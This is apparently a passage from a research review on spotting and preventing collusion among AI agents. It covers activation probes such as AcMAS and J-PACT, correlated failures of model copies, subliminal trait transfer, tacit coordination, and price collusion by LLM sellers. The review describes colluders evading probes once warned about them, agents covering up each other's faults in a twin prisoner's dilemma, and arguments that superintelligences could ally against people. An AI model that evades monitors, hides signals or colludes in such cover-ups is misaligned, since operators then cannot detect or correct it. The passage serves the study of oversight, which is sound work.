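An operator who can compute an agent's activations can usually also read its context, and would find any secret instructions there. But a probe recognised instructions in unfamiliar wording better than a classifier that counted words in the prompts, catching 86% of committee attempts compared with the classifier's 49%. A probe might also help when the goal is in the weights, because the context then contains no instructions. Public messages are often a poor substitute, since in 57% of committee attempts no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote.

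### Detecting hijacked agents

Collusion probes need labelled examples of colluders, which may not exist for a new kind of attack. AcMAS, a detector that Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, designed for hijacked agents, relies mainly on examples of normal work. It averages the activations from harmless runs to get a normal pattern *μ*, then measures how far a new agent's activations *h* point away from it:

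*δ* = 1 − cos(*h*, *μ*)

The value is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. AcMAS flags an agent when *δ* is above 0.12, a threshold the researchers chose using separate test data. It can then push the agent's activations back towards the normal pattern so the agent can keep working.

Xu and colleagues hid malicious text in agents' prompts, tool results and memory. AcMAS had an F1 score of 0.94 when agents worked in coordinated rounds and 0.93 when they worked at different times. The best method that analysed the network of messages scored 0.72 in the coordinated rounds. None of these agents had agreed to collude, so the results show that AcMAS can find agents under an attacker's influence, which helps an operator contain a compromise, but not that it can find collusion.

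Mohsin and Rahman built their own version of the AcMAS detector, because Xu and colleagues had not released the code, and tested it on their committees. It flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. It also flagged 76% of honest agents that had a private brief, but only 19% of those without one. So AcMAS seems to detect that an agent has received unusual instructions. An operator might still want an alarm about a refuser, since someone has tried to recruit it, but the alarm does not prove that the agent agreed to collude.

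### Colluders that know about the probe

Colluders might be able to change their activations if they know an operator is reading them. In *You Can't Escape Your Own Activations*, Das and colleagues (2026) told colluders in NARCBench that a probe was monitoring them. According to Rose and colleagues, the probe still ranked colluders above honest agents about as well as before, but its recall at a fixed threshold could drop sharply.

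These two results are compatible. Suppose colluders usually score 4, honest agents score 1, and the alarm threshold is 3. If a warning lowers everyone's score by 2, colluders still score higher than honest agents but no longer set off the alarm.

Mohsin and Rahman found much the same. Recall fell from 87% to 71% when they warned all the agents about the monitor, and to 55% when they also told the colluders to evade it. False alarms almost disappeared, because honest agents' scores fell too. Setting a new threshold recovered much of the loss, but to do this an operator would have to notice that the scores had moved and have recent examples of honest work.

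In all of these tests, the agents tried to evade the probe only because of something in their prompts. Neither Rose and colleagues nor Mohsin and Rahman trained agents to defeat it, which would be a much harder test of the probe.

### Whether one agent's activations can name its partners

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an investigator can identify an agent's fellow colluders by reading only that agent's activations. Mohsin and Rahman's search over groups identified the colluders exactly, without being given their number, but it used scores from every committee member. It also mostly identified the agents that had received the instructions.

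*Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) reports the closest experiment. It used a method that translates activations into words the model is disposed to say, even if it does not say them. Just before replying, 86% of colluders in NARCBench's committees had words related to misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in this readout, compared with 33% when the same agents had honest instructions.

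Their detector, J-PACT, looks for concepts that two agents share with each other more than with anyone else. If a concept makes up a share *z*_A of one agent's readout and *z*_B of another's, the amount they share is

*g*_AB = √(*z*_A × *z*_B)

J-PACT takes the amount that agents A and B share with each other and subtracts the average amount they share with the other agents. Suppose "conceal" makes up 4% of A's readout, 9% of B's, and 1% each of C's and D's. A and B share √(0.04 × 0.09) = 0.06. A shares 0.02 with each of C and D, and B shares 0.03 with each, so the average is 0.025 and the pair's excess is 0.035. The detector combines these excesses over many concepts and several turns, and the pair with the highest result is the most suspicious.

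J-PACT needs no labelled examples of collusion. Across four models, its AUROC averaged 0.92 on the committees and 0.99 on the card game. In 99% of the collusion runs it detected, it correctly split the four agents into the colluding pair and the honest pair, but the split does not show which pair was colluding. J-PACT was close to chance on Transfer (0.52). There, agents have different jobs, so honest agents can also share concepts that the others lack. Molinari and Bettineschi did not include refusers, so the concepts that colluders shared may partly reflect their similar instructions.

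Xu and colleagues report that hijacked agents' activations are more similar to each other than to those of normal agents. An investigator who had caught one hijacked agent could therefore search for others with similar activations. The investigator would still have to read every agent's activations, and two agents might match because the same malicious text had reached both, even if they had no contact with each other.

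One agent's activations can reveal part of what another has told it. In the card game, Molinari and Bettineschi read out the receiving agent's activations and found words associated with the correct card count in 41% to 62% of hands, depending on the count. They also swapped the activation patterns for "hot" (a favourable count) and "negative". The receiver then read 57% of negative hands as hot, up from 2%. This is strong evidence that the receiver was using the hidden signal, but the experiment did not test whether its activations revealed who had sent the signal.

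Better detectors still could not identify an agent if the probed model's weights and context contain no information about it, because the model computes its activations from those alone. The colluders in these tests knew their partners because their private instructions or messages named them. Probing one colluder might reveal that name, but reading its context would be easier. If two colluders communicate through a cut-out, an investigator who probes one of them may find the cut-out's name and perhaps clues in the relayed messages, such as the original sender's writing style. To learn more, the investigator would have to examine the cut-out or the other agents, which may be impossible if they run on another company's computers.

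## What copies of one model share, and why they fail together

Copies of one model differ only in their contexts and in the random sampling of their outputs. A captor can therefore learn about every copy by experimenting on one, and an input that defeats one copy may defeat them all. This weakness matters most to an operator that relies on compartments to contain a compromise, but a covert group of identical agents shares it.

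### Predicting one copy from another

A short formula describes what an instance does:

*y* = *f*(*W*, *c*, *ε*)

*y* is the reply, *W* the weights, *c* the private context and *ε* chance. The reply depends partly on chance because the model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software usually draws one at random. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) similarly describes a language model as a random process that turns a prompt and context into a range of possible outputs.

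Capturing one agent reveals only its own *c*, but a captor who can also run the model can experiment on a stand-in for any of the others. By contrast, police who arrest a clerk in a human spy ring don't get a copy of the officer to question. The captor may not need the model's weights, because many developers rent out access to their models.

Suppose the managers of Harlow Foods learn which model the buyer's letter writer runs on. They can guess most of its context from the letter they received. They can then give their own copy of the model similar instructions and see how it answers several possible counter-offers before they send anything to the buyer.

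Such a forecast depends on how well they guess the context and how much chance matters, which can be very little. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read official web pages about nine chemicals and list the hazard codes, ten times for each chemical. The smallest model, from the Qwen family, got three chemicals wrong in all ten runs and the other six right every time. One run would have predicted the other nine, although the researchers had set this model to always choose the most likely token.

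Longer outputs vary more. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to write programs for 224 problems. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, two C++ programs for the same problem averaged 0.76 if the same model wrote both and 0.55 if different models did. A rerun therefore shows roughly what another copy would write, but seldom the exact text.

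A captor can also work backwards, trying many contexts to find out which one best explains a reply:

*P*(*c* | *y*) ∝ *P*(*c*) × *P*(*y* | *W*, *c*)

A guessed context becomes more likely if copies that have it give the reply the captor saw more often than copies with other contexts do. Suppose Harlow's managers think the buyer's limit is either £36 million or £40 million, with equal probability. They ask for £38 million, and the buyer's orchestrator replies that it will consider the figure. In reruns, copies give that reply 60% of the time with a £40 million limit and 20% of the time with a £36 million limit. The probability that the limit is £40 million therefore rises from 50% to 75%.

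If the reply comes from the letter writer, whose context never contained the limit, it is equally likely in both cases, so the probability stays at 50% however many reruns the captor does. Similarly, a copy can suggest any number of plausible passwords, but its weights don't reveal which one the operator put in another agent's context. Reruns can expose a secret only if the secret has affected something the captor can observe.

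Secrets that a model made up are an exception. If an operator asks one copy to invent a code word, another copy given the same request may well invent the same word, so it is safer to use a random number generator.

### How a common cause changes the arithmetic

Suppose four agents check each invoice, and each has a 0.1 chance of approving a fraudulent one. If they fail independently, all four approve it with probability 0.1⁴, so the company would miss one fraud in 10,000.

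Safety engineers allow for shared weaknesses with the beta-factor model, which Tunctürk and colleagues apply to AI agents. It assumes that a fraction *β* of each agent's failures comes from a cause that defeats every agent at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. If each agent fails with probability *p*, then

*P*(all *n* fail) = *βp* + (1 − *βp*)*r*ⁿ, where *r* = (*p* − *βp*)/(1 − *βp*)

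The first term is the chance of the common cause. The second is the chance that all the agents fail without it, where *r* is each agent's chance of failing when the common cause is absent. If a tenth of failures have a common cause, the first term is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the second is about 0.00007. The total is about 0.01, so the company misses about one fraud in 100.

| Share of failures with a common cause | All four fail | At least one fails |
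|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.34 |
| 0.01 | 0.0011 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Adding more checkers hardly helps when some of their failures have a common cause. If ten checkers each miss one fraud in ten and fail independently, they all miss the same fraud once in ten billion cases. If a tenth of each checker's failures have a common cause, they all miss one in 100. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a mathematical study of when multi-agent systems help, finds that majority votes also have an error rate below which adding agents cannot take them. It warns that this limit cannot in general be calculated from how often pairs of agents fail together, because two groups can have the same correlation between pairs but differ in how often more than half their members fail at once.

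The average number of agents that fail is 0.4 in every row of the table. A common cause makes the agents more likely to fail together but doesn't raise that average, so whether it does harm depends on the agents' job. If one honest check is enough to stop a fraud, the danger is that all four agents fail. If all four hold the same secret and one leak would expose it, identical copies are safer because their failures tend to coincide.

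These figures assume that bad inputs arise by chance. An attacker with a copy of the model can test inputs in private until one works, then send it to every agent that runs on those weights. Agents probably fail together much more often under such an attack than they do by accident. Different contexts give some protection, since text that hijacks a web reader may not hijack an agent with other instructions and tools.

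### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether they do.

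Researchers had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and all the others were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

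The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher cannot explain them. Many came from parts of the problem that are easy to get wrong. For example, more than one student overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Some of the method's supporters still objected, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about the experiment in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

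*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment by giving the original specification to five coding agent systems, which ran 23 models between them and wrote in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 times expected if their failures had been independent.

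The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. If the points are almost in a line, the circle through them can be enormous. Two programs often failed on exactly the same tests even when they came from different agent systems. This was true of 87 of the 158 such pairs in which both programs failed at least once.

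### Shared mistakes in language models

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists "monoculture collapse" as a risk for all three multi-agent designs it considers. The concern is that agents built on similar models will have similar weaknesses. Several studies have measured how similar those weaknesses are.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to two large sets of multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they took the questions both had got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

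| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If models guessed at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Comparing two models' shared mistakes with random guessing exaggerates how alike they are, because some wrong answers are likely from any model. Tieman and Markou corrected for this by using other models' mistakes to estimate how likely each wrong answer was. They also looked for a way to predict which models would fail together, by having 38 models answer 100 open-ended prompts and compressing each pair's answers together. If one model's text makes the other's easier to compress, the two share patterns.

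They then compared these results with the models' mistakes on ten other sets of questions. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs with the most patterns in common scored 0.167 for shared mistakes, and the pairs with the fewest scored 0.086. Similarity in the meaning of the answers made almost no difference, so two models that seem to say different things may still fail on the same questions.

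Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with

*κ* = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp)/(1 − *c*_exp)

where *c*_obs is how often two models agree and *c*_exp is how often they would agree if they were independent but just as accurate. Suppose two models each give the right answer a probability of 0.8 on questions with four options. Independent models would agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2²/3, or 0.65. If the two really agree 80% of the time, *κ* is (0.80 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.4.

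Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each one with other developers' models in the same group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues also found that accurate models tend to share errors, even after accounting for company, architecture and size. Both studies tested models from before mid-2025, so they do not show whether the trend has continued.

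Shared mistakes are a particular problem when one model checks another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because the similar models were often more accurate, but the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65 after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%.

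### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Copies can also acquire a common trait when an operator trains one on another's output. Cloud and colleagues discovered in 2025 that this can happen even if the output seems to have nothing to do with the trait, and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of numbers.
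2. They discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's favourite, although it has seen only numbers. In one test by Nief and colleagues, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 9% to 50%.

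Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the two models starting from the same weights. Imagine that one weight affects both the model's liking for cats and its choice of numbers. Making the teacher like cats moves this weight from 5 to 6, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. The student starts at 5, and the easiest way for it to reproduce those numbers is to move the same weight upwards, which also makes it like cats more. In real models the change spreads over a great many weights. If Δ_T is the small change that gave the teacher its trait, and Δ_S is the student's first small training step towards the teacher's outputs, then

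Δ_S · Δ_T ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the training data is about. A model with different starting weights may associate the numbers with something else, so it can learn to reproduce them without picking up a preference for cats.

Some later results fit this account. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen students on numbers from teachers built on another model, OLMo. The students named cats, dogs and tigers no more often than before. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes evidence that the trait passes mainly through the few tokens where teachers with different traits would choose differently. Leaving those tokens out of training mostly removes the effect.

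A teacher model can also pass a preference to a student that doesn't share its starting point, but the effect is much weaker. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small student models and compared them with control students whose teachers had no particular preference. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference for the teacher's favoured animal than any control did, with a median gain among them of 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% of students beat every control, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

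Using a different model gave less protection when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the finished text. Tang and colleagues found that this kind of training passed a preference between different models in 26 of the 30 pairs they tested.

Researchers disagree about how much the training method matters. Nief and colleagues found the effect only with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect also largely disappeared when they changed the system instructions between training and testing. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that the effect is usually absent when training changes all the weights, but that penalties limiting those changes can restore it. Tang and colleagues produced the effect by training all the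 weights without such penalties, so it does not require LoRA. Still, it seems fragile, and most of the evidence concerns harmless preferences in small models.

The results still show a limit of filters between compartments. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's number lists with random numbers that matched the originals only in how often each number appeared. In their Pythia models, these lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect. A filter that reads messages one at a time can't detect this signal, because it lies in how often each number appears across all the messages.

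This concerns training, not ordinary messages, because reading a list of numbers in context does not change an agent's weights. The experiments passed on general traits, not facts such as a £40 million limit. The risk arises when an operator trains the next version of its model on its agents' transcripts. A trait from one compartment could then reach every copy of that version, even if a filter had removed all the confidential data.

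### How much independence different models buy

The obvious remedy is to run the agents on different models. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, a single program failed 387 times per million tests on average, while a majority vote among three different programs failed 131 times. Voting removed most of the rare, very bad results, but the worst group of three still failed 419 times.

Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much more reliable voting would make a group of programs if its members failed independently, then measured what share of that improvement the group achieved. Groups of five programs from one model achieved 24% of it, compared with 44% for groups from different models. Changing the style of the prompt made little difference. Giving copies of one model different instructions may therefore do little to make them fail independently, although the prompts in this test varied only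 the approach the model should take, not the information it had.

A majority vote among models can also do worse than the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so correct answers were sometimes outvoted.

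In the test with hazard codes, a vote among three different models failed in only one of 90 runs, but the best model on its own never failed. Voting mainly protects an operator who does not know which model is best. Tunctürk and colleagues also note that the program that counts the votes is a single point of failure. They estimate that a 5% failure rate in that program would cancel most of the vote's advantage over the second-best model.

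Choosing the most accurate models does not always prevent shared mistakes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example in which a group with an average accuracy of 81% got a question wrong because almost all its GPT models made the same mistake. A more varied group with an average accuracy of 72% got it right.

A different company's name on a model is weak evidence that it will fail differently. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that coming from the same company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by only about 7 percentage points on the HuggingFace questions and 2 on Helm. Changing supplier therefore leaves most of the agreement in place. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection.

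*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI-written software safe, gives several reasons why different models can fail together. Companies train on overlapping public data, sometimes build on the same underlying models, and test against the same benchmarks. The proposal recommends measuring how often models fail together, and measuring again whenever one changes. It also notes that different models work from the same specification, so they will all go wrong if it contains an error. Four different models that check an invoice against the same falsified supplier record could all approve it.

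Mixing models has another drawback. The operator has to secure and update several models, and an attacker can look for the weakest. If each agent guards a different secret, the attacker may settle for whichever secret is easiest to get.

### Finding a flaw once and fixing it everywhere

The similarity that lets an attacker practise on one copy also helps the defender. If one agent approves a fraudulent invoice, the operator can load the saved context into a new instance and rerun it, leaving out one item at a time, to find what caused the mistake. The operator can then test the same input on copies in every other role. An operator with four different models would have to repeat much of this work for each.

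The repair can spread in the same way, because every agent that runs on the corrected weights gets the fix, whereas a spy agency has to retrain its people one by one. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) gives some evidence that similarity helps even between different models. It took example refusals that protected one model against harmful requests and tried them on others. The examples worked better when they came from the model that behaved most like the one being protected than when they came from another model by the same company. The advantage over a randomly chosen model was small, between 1 and 4 percentage points across 51 models.

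A covert group that runs on copies of one model is vulnerable for the same reason. An operator that finds one colluder can train a probe on its activations and use it on every other copy, because all the copies have the same weights. The probe would have to be retrained for a different model, so colluders running on a mixture of models would be harder to find.

A correction to shared weights can make every agent fail together if it introduces a new mistake. An operator can reduce this risk by updating a few agents first and keeping the old version ready to restore, but the other agents remain vulnerable to the original flaw until they are updated.

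## Whether copies can collude without exchanging messages

Copies of one model can fail together without any contact, and they might also pursue a shared aim without it. Cutting the channels between agents hinders collusion only if they need a channel to collude. Secret collusion, which Motwani and colleagues described in 2024, may not need a private channel, because agents can hide messages in ordinary text. Tacit collusion involves no messages, so each agent has to work out what the others will do.

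### Making the same choice independently

Suppose two people in separate rooms each name a number from 1 to 100, and they win a prize only if the numbers match. Random guesses would match once in 100 attempts on average. People often do better by choosing numbers that stand out, such as 1, 50 or 100. The economist Thomas Schelling called such choices focal points in 1960. Similarly, two sellers that want high prices but cannot talk might both charge £100 because it is a round number.

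Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested whether more than 20 language models can do this. They measured agreement with the coordination index, the chance that two randomly chosen players make the same choice:

*CI* = the sum over all options *j* of *m*ⱼ(*m*ⱼ − 1)/[*n*(*n* − 1)]

Here *n* is the number of players and *m*ⱼ is the number who choose option *j*. If seven players out of ten choose A and three choose B, the index is (7 × 6 + 3 × 2)/(10 × 9), or 0.53. With four options, random choices would give about 0.25.

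The researchers took 28 questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham and asked each one 90 times, varying the order of the options. When told simply to pick an answer, a group of seven strong open models agreed more often than people did. When told to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, partly because they missed cultural cues.

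Compared with people, the models therefore agreed most easily when they were not trying to. Models from the same family agreed even more, because their answers varied less. Extra reasoning did not help them coordinate. GPT-oss-120B often argued at length and then chose the first option in the list, which was a poor way to coordinate because the researchers had shuffled the lists. An operator could also shuffle the options, file names and labels that each agent sees, to remove some of the cues that copies might use to coordinate.

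Focal points are less useful to colluders that need to do different things. Suppose two copies with identical contexts must take different jobs, and each takes job A with probability *p*. They end up with different jobs with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half. But if their contexts include the labels "agent 1" and "agent 2", they can easily divide the work.

### Reasoning about a twin

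A copy might also predict what another copy will do by considering its own decision. Suppose two agents have both cut corners, and their operator asks each to review the other's work. Each can cover up the other's faults or report them. The numbers are scores for how well each outcome serves each agent's own aims, with the first agent's score first.

| | Second agent covers up | Second agent reports |
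|---|---|---|
| First agent covers up | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First agent reports | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the second agent does, the first scores more by reporting. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the second covers up, and 1 instead of 0 if the second reports. The same is true for the second agent, so both report and score 1 each, although they would have scored 3 each if both had covered up. The dilemma helps the operator because it gives each agent a reason to expose the other.

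Now suppose the agents are copies with the same information, and both know it. The first agent may reason that its copy will make the same decision it does. Both would then score 3 if it covers up and 1 if it doesn't, so it would cover up. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality, and the case is known as the twin prisoner's dilemma.

Philosophers disagree about whether the reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theory recommends the choice that gives the best evidence of a good outcome, so an agent should treat its own decision as evidence of what its copy will do. Causal decision theory considers only what the choice causes. The agent's decision doesn't cause its copy's decision, so on this view the agent should report even if it is certain that the two decisions will match.

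An evidential reasoner does not need that certainty. If it assigns probability *q* to the other agent making the same choice, covering up is worth 3*q* and reporting is worth *q* + 5(1 − *q*), or 5 − 4*q*. Covering up is better when *q* is above 5/7, about 71%.

The threshold also depends on what the agent expects from a copy that does not follow it. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) assumes that if one agent departs from an existing arrangement, the other follows with probability *b* and otherwise carries on as before.

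- If both agents were going to report, switching to a cover-up is worth 3*b* instead of 1, so it pays when *b* is above 1/3.
- If both were going to cover up, switching to reporting is worth 5 − 4*b* instead of 3, so the cover-up lasts as long as *b* is at least 1/2.

When *b* is 0, this is ordinary game theory, in which each agent assumes the others will not react to its choice. When *b* is 1, exact copies choose whatever is best for them jointly. Coordination is harder in large groups. If each of nine other agents independently has a 90% chance of following, the chance that all nine follow is 0.9⁹, or 39%, so a scheme that any one of them can ruin by reporting it is more likely to fail than succeed.

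The argument leads to a cover-up only if the agents believe they face copies in the same position and treat that as a reason to cooperate. Sharing weights guarantees neither condition. An agent that doesn't know which model its reviewer runs on has little reason to expect a copy. Two copies that both reason causally will both report, so they behave identically without colluding. An operator can withhold information about which model the other agents use, but how an agent reasons comes largely from its training.

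### Whether capable systems would act as one

Researchers disagree about whether much more capable AI systems would overcome these obstacles. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Eric Drexler argues that developers can readily avoid collusion among question-answering systems that are far more capable than people. He made the same argument in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* and adapted it for an online post in 2022.

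Drexler argues that collusion is easiest among a few similar actors that communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. It is harder among many different actors with few channels between them, each of which makes a single decision and knows little about its wider situation. It is harder still if one defector can ruin the scheme. Developers can choose the conditions that make collusion harder, and often have other reasons to. For example, several different systems will suggest a wider range of answers, and different critics will catch more mistakes.

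He claims only that some arrangements of untrustworthy systems would resist collusion, so one arrangement that fails doesn't refute him. He accepts that copies of one system might support each other's deceptions, and says that for some purposes developers should treat several copies as a single source of information. But he thinks limits on communication can stop copies from carrying out plans that depend on new shared knowledge. Without a shared clock, they would also struggle to time their actions.

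In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, argued that 20 superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with each other against people. Each could reason about the others' code, or about a range of guesses at it, and cooperate on condition that the others did too. People could not join this bargain because they cannot reason reliably about the code.

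He gives the example of an AI that secretly wants to make paperclips and checks designs from another AI that secretly wants to make staples. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify this commitment, it has a reason to approve a dangerous design even though it has no interest in staples.

*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a blog post responding to Yudkowsky and to the optimistic book *Gaming the Future*, suggests that AGIs (artificial general intelligences) might cooperate voluntarily and keep each other in check, yet still act like an unchecked government towards humans. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* argues that if people gave AGIs incentives to betray each other and side with humans, the AGIs would ally with each other instead.

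Yudkowsky also replied to Drexler directly, saying it was hubris to expect to stop much smarter entities from cooperating when they would all gain from it, since they might find a strategy nobody had foreseen. Drexler answered that general claims about smart entities are not enough to dismiss a promising approach.

Drexler and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about what the systems would know and could prove to each other. To collude, Yudkowsky's checker has to recognise that the designer has made a commitment and verify that it is binding. Drexler expects developers to control what each system learns, whereas Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to infer much of what they withhold. Drexler also describes specialised systems that answer one question at a time, which have fewer opportunities to bargain than the strategists Yudkowsky describes. Both could be right, because two systems that argue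 freely over many rounds may collude while a large and varied group with narrow tasks may not.

### How models treat copies and lookalikes

Experiments on current models can test some of the abilities and habits that a dispute about superintelligence depends on, though they can't settle it. Kundu and colleagues had nine models play a prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0% to 100%. When the researchers didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected, which is equivalent to reporting in the earlier example.

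| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from never to always, and reaches always at a score between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70% of games when the score is 80%, then falls to none |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never cooperates |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices at every score, with a slow rise |

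Most of these models would therefore cooperate with a close lookalike, but only after someone had brought up similarity. This supports Drexler's emphasis on limiting what systems know. In their written reasoning, the models regularly appealed to their own interests and showed little concern for the players' combined welfare, which suggests that they did not cooperate out of loyalty. As the score rose, superrational arguments appeared in up to 96% of the reasoning.

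The models were easy to mislead about similarity. Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were random noise, and three models cooperated even when the researchers said a score existed but was unavailable. An agent could exploit this by falsely telling another agent that they are copies. But cooperation fell when more than two players were involved, and some models cooperated much less when the score described differences instead of similarities.

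Kundu and colleagues also let models read another model's answers and reasoning and judge how similar it was to them. The models consistently rated the other model as highly similar, and cooperated more reliably than when they were given similarity scores. This is poor evidence that models can recognise their own text, because a model that rates almost every other model as similar cannot pick out its copies. But it does mean operators should consider that agents on different models may also cooperate because they judge each other to be similar. Kundu and colleagues cite another experiment in which cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other player to reason as it did, not on whether they were the same model.

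Simply telling a model that it faces itself has a smaller and less consistent effect. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) tested this in a game in which each player decides how much to contribute to a shared pot. Telling the models changed their contributions by at most four points. When told they were playing themselves, most models contributed less if their instructions favoured the group and more if their instructions were selfish. In a further test with four instances of each model, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed more under every set of instructions, but GPT-4o's contributions did not change significantly.

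Copies may become more willing to cooperate as models improve. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models had more favourable attitudes to evidential decision theory. That trend fits Yudkowsky's expectation better than Drexler's. But favourable attitudes would not give an isolated copy the facts it needs to identify its twin, and extra reasoning did not improve coordination in Aharon and colleagues' tests.

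### Sellers that keep prices high

Markets offer some of the clearest examples of tacit collusion because sellers can watch each other's prices without talking. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, an early demonstration, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions had a large effect on prices, and concerns about starting a price war contributed to the high prices. The results also extended to auctions.

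Sellers that use the same model may not even need to think about each other. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, analyse two sellers whose common model recommends prices and learns through retraining. The payoffs in the earlier table show how this could produce high prices, if covering up stands for a high price and reporting for a low one:

- If the model always gives both sellers the same recommendation, a high price earns 3 and a low price earns 1. Retraining on the more profitable choices pushes the model towards high prices.
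- If the recommendations are independent and half of them are high, a high price earns (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 on average and a low price earns (5 + 1)/2 = 3. Retraining pushes the model towards low prices.

Retraining can therefore have the same effect as superrational reasoning, although neither seller's agent has considered what its copy will do.

In Cao and Hu's mathematical model, whether collusion lasts depends on how closely the recommendations follow the language model's internal preference for high or low prices. Below a critical level, prices always become competitive in the long run. Above it, either competitive or collusive prices can last, depending on the preference the model started with. Retraining less often, on larger batches of data, makes collusion more likely to last once the market is moving towards it. Occasional low recommendations can also make collusive pricing look innocent.

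Cao and Hu warn that settings which make a model's answers more reliable and reproducible can push it past the critical level. An operator may want such settings because reproducible mistakes are easier to fix. The result is theoretical, so it shows how collusion could develop but not how often real sellers reach that point.

Mixing different models does not reliably prevent tacit collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that differences between agents can weaken it, but that a difference in size alone can strengthen it. When a 32-billion-parameter model competed against a 14-billion-parameter one, the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Telling the agents to avoid collusion, without saying how, also affected their prices.

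*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) concludes that the tendency to collude is a property of the individual model. Of the three collusive models it identified, the one that held the market at a high price earned the least, because its partners charged a few cents less. Once prices had settled, it lowered its own price in response to only about one in five new undercuts. A tolerant model like this could help keep prices high in a mixed market, even though its rivals take most of the benefit.

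### What a private channel adds

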